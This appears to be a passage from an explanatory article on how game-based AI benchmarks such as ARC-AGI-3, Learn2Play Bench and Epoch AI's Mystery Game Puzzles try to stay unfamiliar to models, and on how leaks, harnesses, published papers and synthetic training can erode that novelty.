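These models could not have memorised solutions to the hidden games unless the games had leaked, so the results show that language models can play well without having read the answers. GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. With the provider adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

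The early ARC-AGI-3 scores are hard to interpret because part of what looked like an inability to learn was forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. Forgetting could also have lowered scores in other unfamiliar games, including the GPT-4 agent's score in Mars.

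GPT-6 Astra did better than ordinary people on both ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench, although its average of 56.1 on Learn2Play Bench seems low beside its ARC-AGI-3 result. The two benchmarks are scored differently, since ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with a typical successful human player, whereas most Learn2Play games compare it with the best possible score. The average student got 31.2 on the Learn2Play games, though the students had no coding tools.

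### A benchmark that keeps its game secret

Another way to prevent preparation is to hide which game the test uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, does this in *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), where the model has to find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI generated the positions from random games, so they are unlikely to appear in any collection of famous matches. It doesn't publish the prompt, the positions or the models' answers.

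Secrecy makes it difficult for developers to train for the test, but it doesn't make the game unfamiliar to the model. A model has to see the position to choose a move, and may recognise the game immediately. Knowing the well-known original probably helps with the variant, as knowing the official Pokémon games can help with fan-made ones. Epoch AI's stated aim is only to reduce preparation for this benchmark.

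The drawback is that outsiders can't judge how much the variant differs from the original, ask a model factual questions about it, or check whether a puzzle has only one best move.

### How a new game stops being new

A new game is unfamiliar only to models whose training ended before it came out. Publishing research on a game can also reveal how it works to later models. Li and colleagues' paper explains what a player has to learn in each of the 20 games, and Tang and colleagues' paper includes examples of the changed rules in Mars. A model trained on these papers will start with information that earlier models had to discover.

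Players and programmers also learn from public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by 29 July 2026, four months after their release. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached about 99% that month with models that had scored far lower without their harness. These scores don't necessarily depend on memorised solutions, but people who knew the public games could design their systems around them. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

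Comparing scores on public and hidden games doesn't settle how much such knowledge helps. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, but the foundation deliberately made the public games easier, so the gap isn't clear evidence of exposure. An experiment with an earlier harness, whose developers knew only three of the public games when they built it, is more informative. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, while the score on another game stayed at 0%. Preparing for a few games can therefore help a lot on some new ones and not at all on others.

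Hidden games can become familiar to a model even if they never leak. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used grids of numbers that each stood for a colour. The testers never told Gemini 3 which colours the numbers stood for, but in its reasoning the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. With ten colours, a random guess would get both right about once in 90 attempts.

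This was in effect an unplanned familiarity probe. The model was unlikely to guess such an arbitrary fact, so its right answer was good evidence of exposure to the benchmark. But the answer didn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, or how much its exposure had helped it solve them.

Researchers can use deliberate probes in the same way to check whether a new game is still unknown to models. They could ask a later model what gets a player promoted in the Learn2Play office game. A model that answered "stealing a colleague's lunch" would almost certainly have read about the game, since common sense suggests that stealing would hurt a player's chances. A wrong answer would be less informative, for the same reasons as with any other rare fact.

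Some games are easier to renew than others. Mars can generate new worlds, and each Learn2Play game can produce new versions with different layouts, characters or details of the hidden rules. This makes memorised answers useless but leaves the general form of the game the same. Changing the form as well takes new design work. ARC Prize is already working on a successor to ARC-AGI-3, which Faisal reports it plans to launch in early 2027.

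### New rules of a familiar kind

A game that nobody has described before can still be of a kind that the model knows well. In the Learn2Play game Model Auditor, the player tests an unknown machine and must predict its outputs. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the machine's hidden numbers, then used Gaussian elimination, a standard textbook method for solving linear equations, to check whether its solution was the only possible one. It scored 100 in both episodes in which it used programs.

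ARC-AGI-3 has the same limitation despite its designers' efforts. One of its public games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. According to ARC Prize, when GPT-6 Astra played it with coding tools, it wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting and predicting the patrols' movements. Nobody had told the model the rules, but it may have learned how to solve mazes from its training data, since programmers have been writing maze solvers for decades.

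The model still had to recognize that it was in a maze and infer what the guards do, which takes more than recall. But its success doesn't show that it could do the same in a game where no familiar method works.

No design can remove familiarity of this kind completely. Tang and colleagues kept their worlds from becoming "completely fantastical", and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 allowed gravity and solid objects, because a player with no usable expectations would have to try actions at random. But researchers can vary how much the expectations help. Mars does this by changing one, two or three kinds of rules, although its worlds also differ in difficulty. A better-controlled version would pair each altered world with an ordinary one that people new to both found equally hard to learn.
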